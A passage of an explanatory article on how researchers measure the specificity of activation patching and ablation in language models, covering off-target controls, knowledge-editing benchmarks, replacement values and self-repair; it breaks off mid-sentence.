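# How the specificity of activation patching and ablation is measured in neural networks

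## What patching and ablation do, and what a specific effect is

In activation patching and ablation, a researcher changes some of the numbers that a trained neural network computes between input and output, looks at how the output changes, and infers what the changed part was doing. Both techniques belong to mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. The quality of the inference depends on how specific the intervention is. If the change disturbs much besides the part being studied, the output will still change, often a lot, but the researcher will learn very little from it.

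Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position. This vector is called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back, so at any depth it is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the earlier layers have added. At the final position, the network converts this sum into one score, called a logit, for every possible next token. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

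Each layer contains attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block. Attention heads move information between positions. In a sentence about the Colosseum, for example, a head can copy information from the landmark's position to the end of the sentence, where the network produces the next word. The MLP block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

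An activation is a number or vector that the network computes at one of these points while processing an input. A component is a named part of the network, such as a head, an MLP block or a single neuron. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) use "neuron" for a single entry of an activation vector, and note that the features people care about often don't correspond to single neurons. This is why researchers study subspaces, which are sets of directions in activation space, where each direction is a weighted mix of many neurons.

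All of these can serve as mediators, meaning intermediate causes between input and output. Mueller and colleagues write the effect of one mediator as

IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here IE is the indirect effect, x is the input, m is a measurement of the output, z₁ is the mediator's value without intervention, and z₂ is the value the researcher sets it to. Patching and ablation differ in where z₂ comes from.

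### One patch and one ablation

A worked example from Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, uses the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". To patch, a researcher:

1. picks an activation, say the output of one MLP block;
2. runs the network on the Louvre prompt (the source) and saves that activation;
3. runs the network on the Colosseum prompt (the destination), overwriting the activation with the saved one and letting everything downstream recompute;
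4. compares the scores for "Rome" and "Paris" with those of the untouched runs.

Ablating the same block requires no source run. The researcher runs the Colosseum prompt and replaces the MLP output with something uninformative, such as zeros or the block's average output over a dataset.

The usual measurement is the logit difference, here the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris". Recovery rescales it, so that 0 means the intervention did nothing and 1 means it carried the output all the way to the source prompt's answer:

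recovery = (patched − destination) / (source − destination)

where each term is the logit difference in that run. With invented numbers:

| Run | Rome | Paris | Logit difference | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colosseum prompt, untouched | 14 | 10 | +4 | 0 |
| Louvre prompt, untouched | 10 | 14 | −4 | 1 |
| Colosseum prompt, MLP output patched from Louvre | 11 | 13 | −2 | 0.75 |
| Colosseum prompt, MLP output ablated | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0.5 |

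In the last row, the ablation put no information about Paris into the network and the Paris logit fell, yet the formula gives the ablation half the full score. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch that indiscriminately damages the model pushes its output towards uniform, which is enough to move the logit difference in the hoped-for direction. They advise checking the individual answers as well.

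They still trust the logit difference more than the alternatives. It is unaffected by components that raise the logits of "Rome" and "Paris" equally, such as those that make any place name more likely. It is also roughly additive across components, unlike probability. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is a stricter measure. "Interchange intervention" is another name for patching, and IIA is the share of patched runs whose output matches the hypothesis's prediction. Suppose the hypothesis is that this MLP output carries the landmark's city. Then patching from the Louvre should make the answer "Paris", and patching from the Kremlin should make it "Moscow". If 150 of 200 patched runs give the predicted city, IIA is 0.75. The patched run in the table counts as a hit. If it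 had ended with Rome at 12.5 and Paris at 12, it would have counted as a miss, even though most of the original gap had closed. Heimersheim and Nanda note that all-or-nothing scores like this can hide components that contribute to an answer without changing it, so they are better for confirming a hypothesis than for finding one. An ablation has no IIA in this sense, because the average it inserts comes from no particular landmark, so the hypothesis doesn't predict a particular city.

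### Why an effect alone is weak evidence

Patching the entire residual stream at the final position, after the last layer, gives a recovery of exactly 1 for any pair of prompts, whether they concern landmarks, arithmetic or French verbs. The network computes its answer from that vector alone, so the perfect score reflects the network's architecture rather than anything specific to the task. Ablations near the input can be just as unspecific. Zeroing out the token vectors makes every task fail, so a failure on landmark questions doesn't show that those vectors store the landmarks' locations.

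Real experiments fall somewhere between this and a clean result, and you can't tell where from the effect size alone. Heimersheim and Nanda observe that the activations on "The Colosseum is in" carry many pieces of information, such as that the text is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum, and that the sentence states a fact about a location. An ablation hurts performance if the activations matter for any of these. A patch is narrower because it changes only what differs between the two prompts. Patching from an Italian version of the sentence traces the language, and patching between "is in the city of" and "is in the country of" traces which attribute of the landmark the network retrieves.

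That is an advantage of patching over ablation, but it is limited by the choice of prompts. The Colosseum and the Louvre differ in city, but also in country, age, type of building, and the words that tend to follow their names, and a patch carries over all of these differences. Patching also misses components that process what the prompts share. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, one prompt asks which country Angela Merkel leads and the other asks the same about Joe Biden. Patching between them will find components that distinguish the politicians but miss those that register that the answer should be a country.

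### Three questions under one name

When researchers call an intervention specific they can mean quite different things, and the evidence for one is not evidence for another.

An intervention is specific if it changes only the intended output. For example, after changing the network's answer from Rome to Paris, the researcher checks whether the text is still grammatical English and whether the network's other answers are unchanged. The intended change is called the target effect, and changes to anything that should stay the same under the hypothesis are off-target effects. Most specificity scores measure how far the target effect exceeds the off-target ones. Some papers call this selectivity.

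A matched control tests whether only this part of the network produces the effect. It is an intervention of the same kind and size on a part that nobody claims carries the concept. If patching a randomly chosen block of the same width also changes the output from Rome to Paris, the effect is not specific to the original part.

A negative result can be misleading, though, because networks contain redundancy. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two toy circuits. In the first, component C gives the right output if A *or* B carries the right information, so corrupting A alone changes nothing, even though restoring A alone in a corrupted run is enough to restore the answer. In the second, C needs A *and* B, so corrupting either one breaks the answer, and restoring either one alone does nothing. "Only this part" can therefore mean that the part is necessary or that it is sufficient, and the direction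 of the patch determines which of these the experiment tests. Real models do contain "or" circuits. When certain attention heads are ablated, backup heads compensate, which makes the ablated heads look less important than they are. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup made up about 70 per cent of the lost contribution.

A specific effect should occur only on inputs where the concept matters. For example, a head that carries landmark locations should make little difference to the model's predictions on a passage of computer code. Heimersheim and Nanda state plainly that a patching result doesn't show how the model behaves outside the prompts the researcher used, so researchers need to test this in a separate experiment on other inputs.

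An intervention can do well on two of these and fail the third. For example, a neuron might raise the logit for "Paris" on all text. Switching it off changes only one output, and perhaps no other neuron does the same job, but it would be a mistake to say that the neuron represents the location of the Louvre, because it acts on every input. Two redundant heads that each carry only the landmark are specific in their outputs and inputs, but neither is the only component responsible.

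### Lesions and double dissociation

Neuropsychologists faced this problem long before activation patching existed, when they inferred the function of brain regions from what patients with lesions could no longer do. If a patient with damage to region A fails at task 1 but manages task 2, that doesn't establish that A serves task 1. Task 1 may just be harder, so that damage almost anywhere would impair it first.

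A double dissociation addresses this problem by adding a second patient, with damage elsewhere, who shows the reverse pattern, with task 1 intact and task 2 lost. Difficulty can't explain both patients, since each task would have to be harder than the other. The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber named the pattern in 1955. The textbook example pairs the patients H.M. and K.F. After surgery on both temporal lobes, H.M. could repeat a string of digits normally but formed almost no new lasting memories. K.F. could hold only a digit or two in mind but learned new material over the long term.

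The method contributed a crossed design that tests each of two lesions on the same two tasks. The design applies directly to networks, where researchers can ablate head A and head B separately, measure both tasks after each ablation, and check whether each ablation hurts a different task more. A single ablation that hurts the target task more than a comparison task is still open to the old objection that the target task may be the more fragile of the two.

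### Woodward's two kinds of specificity

The philosopher James Woodward gave the idea a general form in his 2010 account of causes in biology. In *On Calcott's permissive and instructive cause distinction*, Bourrat (2019) restates the idea and distinguishes two notions within it.

One kind of causal specificity is influence, a concept Woodward took from David Lewis, in which many different settings of the cause produce many different settings of the effect. In the standard example, a radio's power switch and dial both affect what comes out of the speaker, but the switch only turns the sound on or off, while the dial selects among stations. In *Measuring Causal Specificity* (2015), Griffiths and co-workers proposed measuring influence by the mutual information between cause and effect when an experimenter sets the cause, which is how much the setting tells you about the outcome. This is 3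 bits for a dial with eight equally likely positions when the radio is on, and 1 bit for the switch when on and off are equally likely and the dial is left alone.

Ablation only compares a model's output with and without a component. If the model fails without the component, that doesn't show whether the component carries the specific information the answer depends on or whether the model needs it to work at all. Patching replaces the component's activation with its activation from another input. If patching from prompts about many different landmarks changes the output to each landmark's city, that is much better evidence that the component carries the city.

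Woodward's other notion is one cause, one effect. Smoking scores badly here, since it has many effects besides lung cancer, and lung cancer scores badly too, since asbestos also causes it. These are the questions about unintended outputs and about other responsible parts, in a different vocabulary. Bourrat measures the one-to-one notion between settings of the cause C and states of the effect E with

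VI = H(E | Ĉ) + H(Ĉ | E)

where H is entropy (uncertainty in bits) and the hat marks a cause that the experimenter sets. The first term is above zero when a setting of the cause leaves the effect partly undetermined, the second when several settings lead to the same effect. The sum is zero only if each setting goes with exactly one effect and the reverse.

*Measuring Causal Specificity* makes explicit that the specificity of a cause is not well defined without a probability distribution over its settings. The same radio scores close to zero if the dial is on one station nearly all the time. Likewise, a network component's specificity depends on the prompts used to measure it.

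### Control tasks for probes

The measure most similar to today's specificity scores comes from work on probes. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. High accuracy might mean that the activations encode the property, or that the probe learned the task by itself.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) used a control task to separate what a representation encodes from what a probe memorises. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label from the 45 part-of-speech tags used in the real task, kept that label wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, the probe can only succeed by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

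On the first layer of the language model ELMo, a probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3 per cent accuracy on the real task and 92.8 on the control, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 4.5. A linear probe was almost as accurate on the real task, at 97.2 per cent, but reached only 71.2 on the control, which gave it a selectivity of 26.0. Selectivity can also rank layers differently from accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

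Hewitt and Liang estimated what a probe would score if there were nothing to find, and subtracted that from its actual score. This baseline depends on how "nothing to find" is defined. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a baseline but objects to this one. The control task always gives "love" the same label, although in real English it is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. The best control model therefore only has to memorise labels, in a task that hardly resembles language.

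Later work designs controls to test for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a given hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting where in the text a state came from. One control gives every state at a position the same random label, which a probe can predict from position alone. Another shuffles the true labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis had a higher AUROC than this shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure.

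Even a selective probe only reads activations, so it cannot show whether the network uses the information it finds. Mueller and colleagues list this lack of causal checks, along with the lack of consistent baselines, among the weaknesses that likely led researchers to move from probing to intervention.

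## Deciding what should change and what should stay the same

To measure off-target effects, the researcher has to choose a set of outputs that should stay the same, called the off-target set. The same intervention can score well against one set and badly against another, so "this patch is specific" means little until you know which outputs the researcher checked.

A patch that changes a model's answer to "Paris is in the country of" from France to Italy can fail any one of several specificity checks and pass the rest. A researcher could check whether the model can still add two numbers, whether it still names the Seine as the river in Paris, whether it still places Lyon in France, whether its probabilities for other words have moved, or whether internal features unrelated to countries have shifted.

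### Where to look for side effects

Testing an unrelated task is the coarsest check. *Criterion I3* in Mechanistic Validity, an online set of criteria for interpretability claims, calls for running the same ablation at the same strength on a control task and showing that performance on the target task drops substantially more. This check is good at exposing hubs, which are components that many computations pass through, because ablating a hub damages arithmetic along with geography, but it is poor at separating a concept from its neighbours. For example, a component that stores all of the model's information about Paris would pass an arithmetic check because ablating it would have little effect on arithmetic.

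The same criterion describes a closer control for a subspace that supposedly carries the grammatical number of a sentence's subject. The researcher patches the subspace and measures IIA separately for the subject's number and the object's number. In the page's example, an IIA of 0.48 for the subject and 0.04 for the object would count as specific. For facts about places, *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) does the equivalent by testing other attributes of the same place. This detects a patch that replaces all of Paris's attributes with Rome's, but it doesn't show whether the patch also changed facts about other places, such as Lyon.

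For Lyon, the researcher needs inputs where the concept is absent or irrelevant. Researchers who study knowledge editing have the most experience with such inputs. Knowledge editing rewrites a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a factual question. Although an edit is permanent and a patch lasts for one run, both require the researcher to decide which other outputs should change. The CounterFact benchmark tests each edit on neighbourhood prompts, which ask about other subjects that share the old answer. If an edit makes the model say that the Louvre is in Rome, the model should still say that other Paris landmarks are in Paris.

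Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, showed how much the wording of these prompts affects the results. They put the edited statement, such as "The Louvre is in Rome", in front of each prompt about a different subject. After an edit with the ROME method, the model GPT-J ranked the correct answer above the newly inserted one on 79 per cent of the ordinary prompts but only 33 per cent of the prefixed ones. The unedited model also dropped, from 83 to 63 per cent, so the prefix itself explains part of the fall. MEMIT, a method that spreads an edit over several layers, did better than simple fine-tuning on the ordinary prompts (82 against 79 per cent) but worse on the prefixed ones (40 against 54 per cent). Prompts that mention the concept without depending on it are therefore a harder test than prompts that leave it out.

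All of these checks look at a few chosen answers. In an example from Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues, the Louvre edit also raised the logits of words related to Rome, such as "Vatican", which a comparison of "Paris" with "Rome" would miss. They therefore measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before the edit, P, and after it, P*:

KL = Σ P(w) log [P(w) / P*(w)]

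The sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary, and the result is zero only if the two distributions are identical. KL detects changes the researcher didn't think to list, but it doesn't distinguish a harmless swap between synonyms from a new factual error. It also counts intended changes, so it is best suited to prompts where nothing should change.

Perplexity, a related measure that takes less compute, is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each actual next token in a text. It uses only one probability per position, so it doesn't change when probability shifts among the other tokens. Averaging over a long text can also hide serious damage to the model's predictions on a rare topic.

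The remaining option is to look inside the network. Networks can represent more features than they have dimensions, which forces some feature directions to overlap. As Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a readout along one direction then also picks up the features that overlap with it. If two directions of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.3, moving an activation 5 units along one shifts the readout along the other by 1.5. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) separates an edit's side effects on facts about the same entity from those on seemingly unrelated facts nearby in the model's hidden space, and notes that tests built around entities often miss the second kind. Internal measurements can help identify which outputs to test, but they can't replace those tests, because later layers may not use the feature that moved.

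### Changes that follow from the intended one

If a patch makes the model treat Paris as a city in Italy, the model's answer about the language spoken there should change to Italian. Counting that change as an off-target effect would penalise the patch for working, and would favour a patch that only replaces the word "France" in one type of sentence and leaves the model's other answers about Paris unchanged.

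Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call these consequences ripple effects. Moving Rome from Italy to France, for instance, should also change the country of the Colosseum and the language of Rome. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has six kinds of test, which they illustrate with an edit that gives the musician Prince an additional sibling, Nicholas Carminowe:

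| Test | Example | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is Carminowe's sibling? | Changes |
| Compositionality I | What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | Changes |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Changes |
| Subject aliasing | Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | Changes |
| Preservation | Is Tyka Nelson still his sibling? | Stays |
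| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | Stays |

To generate the tests, Cohen and colleagues listed by hand, for each of 54 relations, which others depend on it. The list for "mother" includes sibling, aunt and uncle. Relations missing from a list are expected to stay the same, so if one is left out by mistake, a correct change counts as an error. Their own examples show this problem. The table above follows them in expecting Prince's mother to stay the same, but they also give a rule that siblings share a mother, so a new sibling could change who his mother is. They acknowledge that it is unclear how to determine automatically what an edit should affect.

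Editing methods do badly on these tests, averaging between 38 and 66 per cent across models. Checking only for preservation would miss much of this failure. In *SUIT* (2025), which tested 100 edits to facts about popular entities, the method AlphaEdit scored a perfect 1.000 on preservation but 0.210 on logical generalization.

RippleEdits also measures preservation narrowly, checking only whether the other items on a list survive, such as Prince's other siblings. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, divided the facts around each edit into those that must change and those that must stay the same. Across five methods on GPT-J, an average of 62.5 per cent of the first group changed correctly, and the edits broke 64.7 per cent of the second. AlphaEdit broke 71.2 per cent of the second group.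 The two evaluations aren't matched, so the contrast with AlphaEdit's perfect preservation score is only suggestive, but it shows how much a verdict can depend on the choice of facts.

Patching experiments don't always use the same criteria as the editing literature for what should change. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes a test that treats a city's country, continent and language as three separate variables. If patching the country changes the answer about language, the test counts that as a mistake, whereas RippleEdits would require the change.

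Whether patching a city's country should also change its language depends on how the model represents the two facts. If the model infers the language from the country, a patch to the country before that step should change the language. If it stores them as independent facts about the city, the language should stay the same. An imprecise patch that carries over both facts at once is therefore hard to distinguish from a precise patch in a model that infers one from the other, because both change the language.

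Using a source city whose main language differs from its country's could help show whether a patch changes only the country or also carries over the city's language. Suppose a researcher patches the country information from Montreal into a prompt about the language of Rome. If the answer becomes "English", the model has probably inferred it from Canada, whereas "French" would probably mean that the patch also carried over Montreal's own language.

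### Controls that cannot get worse

Even a sensible off-target set can make an ablation look specific when it isn't. If a model already fails the control task, ablation can't reduce its accuracy further, so the ablation will look specific to whatever task the model could do. This floor effect has a counterpart, the ceiling effect, in which the control task is so easy that the model can lose a lot of confidence and still answer correctly.

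Here is an invented case with one question from each of three tasks. The numbers are the probabilities of the correct answer before and after an ablation, and the changes use natural logarithms.

| Question | Before | After | Correct? | Change in log-probability | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target task | 0.80 | 0.10 | Yes → no | −2.08 | −3.58 |
| Control the model fails | 0.08 | 0.01 | No → no | −2.08 | −2.15 |
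| Control the model finds easy | 0.99 | 0.55 | Yes → yes | −0.59 | −4.39 |

The ablation destroys accuracy on the target task and leaves accuracy on both controls unchanged. However, the correct answer became eight times less likely on both the target and the hard control, so the two were equally damaged when measured by log-probability. Log-probability has no floor, so it can keep falling after the answer is already wrong.

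Probability compresses differences near 1. The log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), spread those differences out again, and on that scale the ablation harmed the easy control task most. A continuous measure avoids the false pass that the control got when measured by accuracy, but which task suffered most still depends on the scale, so the researcher should choose the scale before seeing the result.

Floors like this are common in practice. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, gave an unedited Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters 2,000 of the ZsRE dataset's questions for measuring specificity, which editing researchers use. Its answers agreed with the dataset's on only about 33 per cent of the questions. Even on those, it matched the reference wording only 0.5 per cent of the time, a score that an edit can hardly lower. One reason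 is that a model may write "MIT" where the dataset has the full name.

A more lenient score can instead miss damage caused by an edit. It gives the model the earlier words of the reference answer and counts how many of the next tokens the model predicts. On questions where the model's own answer disagreed with the dataset's, the model still got 37.6 per cent of tokens right. For example, "Institute of Technology" is a good guess after "Massachusetts" whatever the question was. An edit could erase the underlying knowledge without lowering this part of the score.

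One remedy is to test only what the model gets right beforehand, as both Cohen and colleagues and *MIB* do. This removes the floor but not ceilings, and it reduces coverage. On recently added facts, only 29 per cent of Cohen and colleagues' test questions passed the filter for GPT-2, so the result does not cover the rest.

The denominator must also include only facts the model got right before the edit. Huang, Liu and colleagues apply this condition when they count broken facts, but their formula divides by all the facts that should stay the same. If a model gets 40 out of 100 such facts right and an edit breaks 30 of them, the formula gives 30 per cent, although the edit broke three-quarters of the facts the model had right.

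Liu and colleagues prefer not to use reference answers. They compare the model's output distributions before and after the edit, most simply by computing the KL divergence between them at the last token of the question. This works just as well on questions the model gets wrong, because the edited model is compared with the original model rather than with a correct answer.

### Criteria for a grammar detector

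Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, give a good example of falsifiable expectations. They asked whether language models contain features that detect ungrammatical sentences and make them less probable. If so, removing these features should make ungrammatical sentences more probable without changing the probability of well-formed ones.

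They used BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other, which differs by one word, is not. The pairs cover 13 phenomena, such as subject–verb agreement. They searched for candidate detectors using sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which express an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. In six models with between 124 million and 9 billion parameters, they ranked the features at four depths by how much more strongly each fired on the ungrammatical sentences, and ablated the top ones by setting them to zero. As a matched control, they ablated an equal number of randomly chosen features.

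A phenomenon counted as confirmed only if it met three criteria at the same layer:

1. The ablation raises the log-probability of ungrammatical sentences, by significantly more than the random control does.
2. It changes the log-probability of well-formed sentences by less than 0.05 (about 5 per cent in probability), and not significantly differently from the random control.
3. After the ablation, ungrammatical sentences are more probable than well-formed ones, and the gap is significantly greater than under the random control.

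Most phenomena met the first criterion, including all 13 in each of the two smaller Gemma models, but very few met the second. When statistical significance was required for every criterion, only one of the 78 combinations of phenomenon and model met all three, and it was in GPT-2.

For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2, ablating the 15 top features raised the log-probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.26, against −0.02 for the random control, but it also raised the log-probability of well-formed sentences by 0.23. The features seem to affect the probability the model assigns to sentences in general, with only a slightly larger effect on ungrammatical ones. Without the result for well-formed sentences, they would have looked like grammar detectors. Ablating only the top feature mostly failed the second criterion too, so the problem wasn't just that the group of 15 included some unrelated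 features.

The criteria also have flaws. The third compares the two sentences' probabilities after the ablation rather than how much each one changed. For agreement between determiners and nouns ("this book", "these books"), the ablation raised the probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.19 and of well-formed ones by 0.05. This is the right pattern, but the ablation failed the criterion because the well-formed sentences remained more probable overall. The second criterion can fail an ablation for changing well-formed sentences less than the random control does. With irregular word forms, their probability changed by 0.016 under the ablation and 0.029 under the control, and the ablation failed because the difference was significant.

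We can see these flaws only because Hardy and Padó stated the rules exactly and published the control values beside the results. Their negative result also doesn't rule out grammar detectors in models. As they point out, their ranking may have picked the wrong features, the SAEs may have merged the right ones into others, or the detectors may be spread over several layers.

### Writing the list before measuring

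Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, build this kind of commitment into the method itself. Before training a subspace, the researcher lists the possible answers to each prompt and gives a rule for what a patch should do to them. For prompts that may or may not ask about the patched attribute, the rule is

τ = γ q(source) + (1 − γ) q(base)

q is the model's probability distribution over the listed answers, and τ is the distribution it should have after the patch. The researcher sets γ to 1 if the prompt asks about the patched attribute and to 0 if it doesn't. When γ is 0, the researcher explicitly predicts no change and compares the patched output with the model's original output, even if the original is factually wrong.

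Muratore and Mathis also track the total probability of the listed answers, which helps identify patches that only appear to succeed. If a patch leaves a total probability of only 0.05 on country names, including 0.04 on Italy, then Italy holds 80 per cent of the listed probability, but the model will almost certainly produce something else.

The same discipline works for any patch or ablation:

1. Write down what the part is supposed to carry and what the model is supposed to derive from it. This decides whether the language of Paris should follow its country.
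2. Label every test prompt "changes to this answer", "stays the same" or "no prediction". Keep the last group out of the score, but report it.
3. Include close controls, such as other attributes of the same city, and distant ones, such as arithmetic. Add some prompts that mention the concept without depending on it, and measure KL divergence where nothing should change.
4. Run the untouched model on everything. Replace controls that sit at a floor or ceiling, or score them with a continuous measure, and settle any filtering now.
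5. Fix the scale, the matched control and the largest change that will still count as "the same".
6. Intervene, and report the result for each group of prompts separately. Mark any prompt added after this point as exploratory.

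## Choosing the replacement value and the strength

After fixing the off-target set, the researcher chooses what value to write into the component and how far to move its activation. Both choices usually change the target and off-target effects by different amounts, so the same component can look specific under one ablation and unspecific under another.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 9 when the answer is Paris and 11 when it is Rome. Setting it to 10 on every prompt removes the information about the city. Setting it to 0 on every prompt also removes this information, but 0 is far below even the Paris value. Any later component that uses low values as a signal for Paris then receives an abnormally strong Paris signal on every prompt, including prompts about arithmetic.

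*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls these two kinds of damage deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the component's information about the input, and only this damage shows how much the network needs that information. Spoofing is the harm caused by what the new value adds, either because the network treats the prompt as a different one or because the value conflicts with the other activations and produces a state that never arose in training.

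### What each replacement removes and adds

| Replacement | What it removes | What it adds | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Everything, including the component's constant average | A value that may be far from any usual one | Inflates both effects |
| Mean over a dataset | Whatever varies across that dataset | The average, including what its prompts share | Misses shared information on target prompts; can spoof on controls |
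| Resample, from a random input | Information about this input | Information about an unrelated input | Inflates both effects and adds noise |
| Counterfactual input | Only what differs between the two prompts | The other prompt's version of it | Misses what the prompts share, for target and controls alike |
| Optimal constant | Information about this input | As little as any constant can | Smallest possible loss on the task it was fitted to, but not on others |

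Spoofing matters especially on control tasks. If a component carries nothing that a control task uses, deleting its information does no harm there, and any off-target effect comes from the replacement value. Zero ablation can therefore make a specific component look as if many tasks rely on it. Mean ablation can do the same if the researcher averages activations over landmark prompts and inserts the result into arithmetic prompts, because the average still indicates that the text is about a landmark.

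Li and Janson's remedy is to search for the least harmful constant:

a* = arg minₐ E[L(M(x; A = a), M(x))]

M(x) is the network's normal output, M(x; A = a) is its output with component A held at a, and L is the loss between the two, averaged over the task's prompts. The optimal constant is the value of a that minimizes L, and it is estimated by starting from the mean and improving it by gradient descent. In theory, no replacement chosen without reference to the input can do better. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, so its expected loss is the average of their losses, which can't be lower than the smallest of them. Because the optimal constant also reveals nothing about the input, any loss above its own under zero, mean or resample ablation must be spoofing.

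Li and Janson found that this extra loss was large when they tested GPT-2 small on indirect object identification (IOI), where the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1 per cent of the loss under zero ablation, 33.0 per cent of that under mean ablation and 17.7 per cent of that under resampling, so most of the loss under those three methods came from spoofing. Optimal ablation also ranked the components most similarly to counterfactual patching, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.590 for zero ablation.

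The optimal constant can bias a measurement of specificity. If the researcher fits it on landmark prompts and then uses it on arithmetic, this minimises the target effect but not the off-target effect, which makes the component look less specific than it is. Fitting a separate constant for each task is fairer if the question is how much each task needs the component's information, but the results then no longer describe the side effects of one intervention. The answers in the dataset should also be balanced, because if two-thirds of them are Paris, the best constant may simply favour Paris.

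### Self-repair

Even with a well-chosen replacement, the measured effect on the target task can be misleadingly small if later components compensate for the loss, as the backup heads mentioned earlier do. Researchers call this self-repair. For example, if a head adds 3 to the correct answer's logit and later heads add 2 more than usual once it is removed, the logit falls by only 1. If the correct answer's logit on a control task also falls by 1, with no compensation, the ablation looks unspecific even though the head contributes three times as much to the target task.

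In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu trace the history of this observation. Earlier studies found backup heads in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit and, in Chinchilla 7B, compensation between whole layers, which they named the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda attributed part of self-repair to layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream, and part to a sparse set of neurons. They concluded that self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

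Ahmad and colleagues argue that there is one. In their account the "repairing" components were already working against the ablated one in the intact network, and ablation merely releases that opposition. An ordinary ablation can't test this, since it compares only two states. They instead moved the component through a range of doses, defined for a pair of prompts with opposite answers as

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

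where v is the value written in, m is the midpoint of the component's activations on the two prompts, and Δ is its activation on the partner prompt minus its activation on this one. For the invented neuron on a Paris prompt, m is 10 and Δ is 2. Leaving it at 9 gives a dose of +1, the midpoint gives 0, and the Rome value gives −1. Zero ablation gives +10, which strengthens the Paris signal tenfold.

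The experiments used four instruction-tuned models with between 7 and 9 billion parameters, which had to judge statements true or false. In each, one or two neurons carried a little over half of the model's total effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues set these core neurons to several doses and measured how much each later component contributed to the verdict at each dose. Its contribution followed an approximately straight line:

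E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the contribution at the neutral dose, and γ is how strongly the component responds to the core. A component with negative γ is a counterweight. For one such neuron in Gemma 2, the line fitted for true statements has own = −0.33 and γ = −0.73. The neuron therefore lowers the margin for the correct verdict by 1.06 in the intact model but by only 0.33 at the neutral dose, and it raises the margin by 0.40 when the core takes its opposite value. Someone who compared only the intact and ablated models would see the neuron's contribution rise by 0.73 and might conclude that it had become active to compensate for the ablation.

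Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably to the core, and 52 of those acted as counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues had picked these components because their output weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so the proportion doesn't generalize to all components. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the line. All seven were counterweights, and earlier work had labelled five of them as backups.

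The evidence supports gradual opposition better than it supports an exact law. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the two doses in between with a median error of 9 per cent of each component's range, but a quadratic curve predicted them better. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out genuine repair elsewhere, by a component that does almost nothing in the intact model and becomes active only after an ablation.

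The same small drop means something different under each explanation. If the opposition was there all along, the drop correctly measures the component's net effect but understates its direct contribution. If a dormant backup switched on, the drop understates the net effect as well. In either case, ablating the component together with its suspected backups gives a useful second measurement, provided the researcher does the same for the control task.

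The dose formula also shows that the standard methods give little control over the dose. On balanced data, replacing a component with its mean gives a dose near neutral on average, but a pair with a small contrast can receive a very large dose. The largest that Ahmad and colleagues recorded was 5.1. Resampling from a balanced set of prompts for the same task roughly amounts to leaving the component alone half the time and swapping it completely the other half.

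### Why patching and ablation can disagree

Patching and ablation can disagree about a component even in a network with no self-repair at all. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this for a simplified network in which several carriers each add a term to the residual stream and the answer depends on the sign of a weighted sum, the margin. If α is a carrier's level on a given prompt and β is its weight in the margin, then on the receiving prompt

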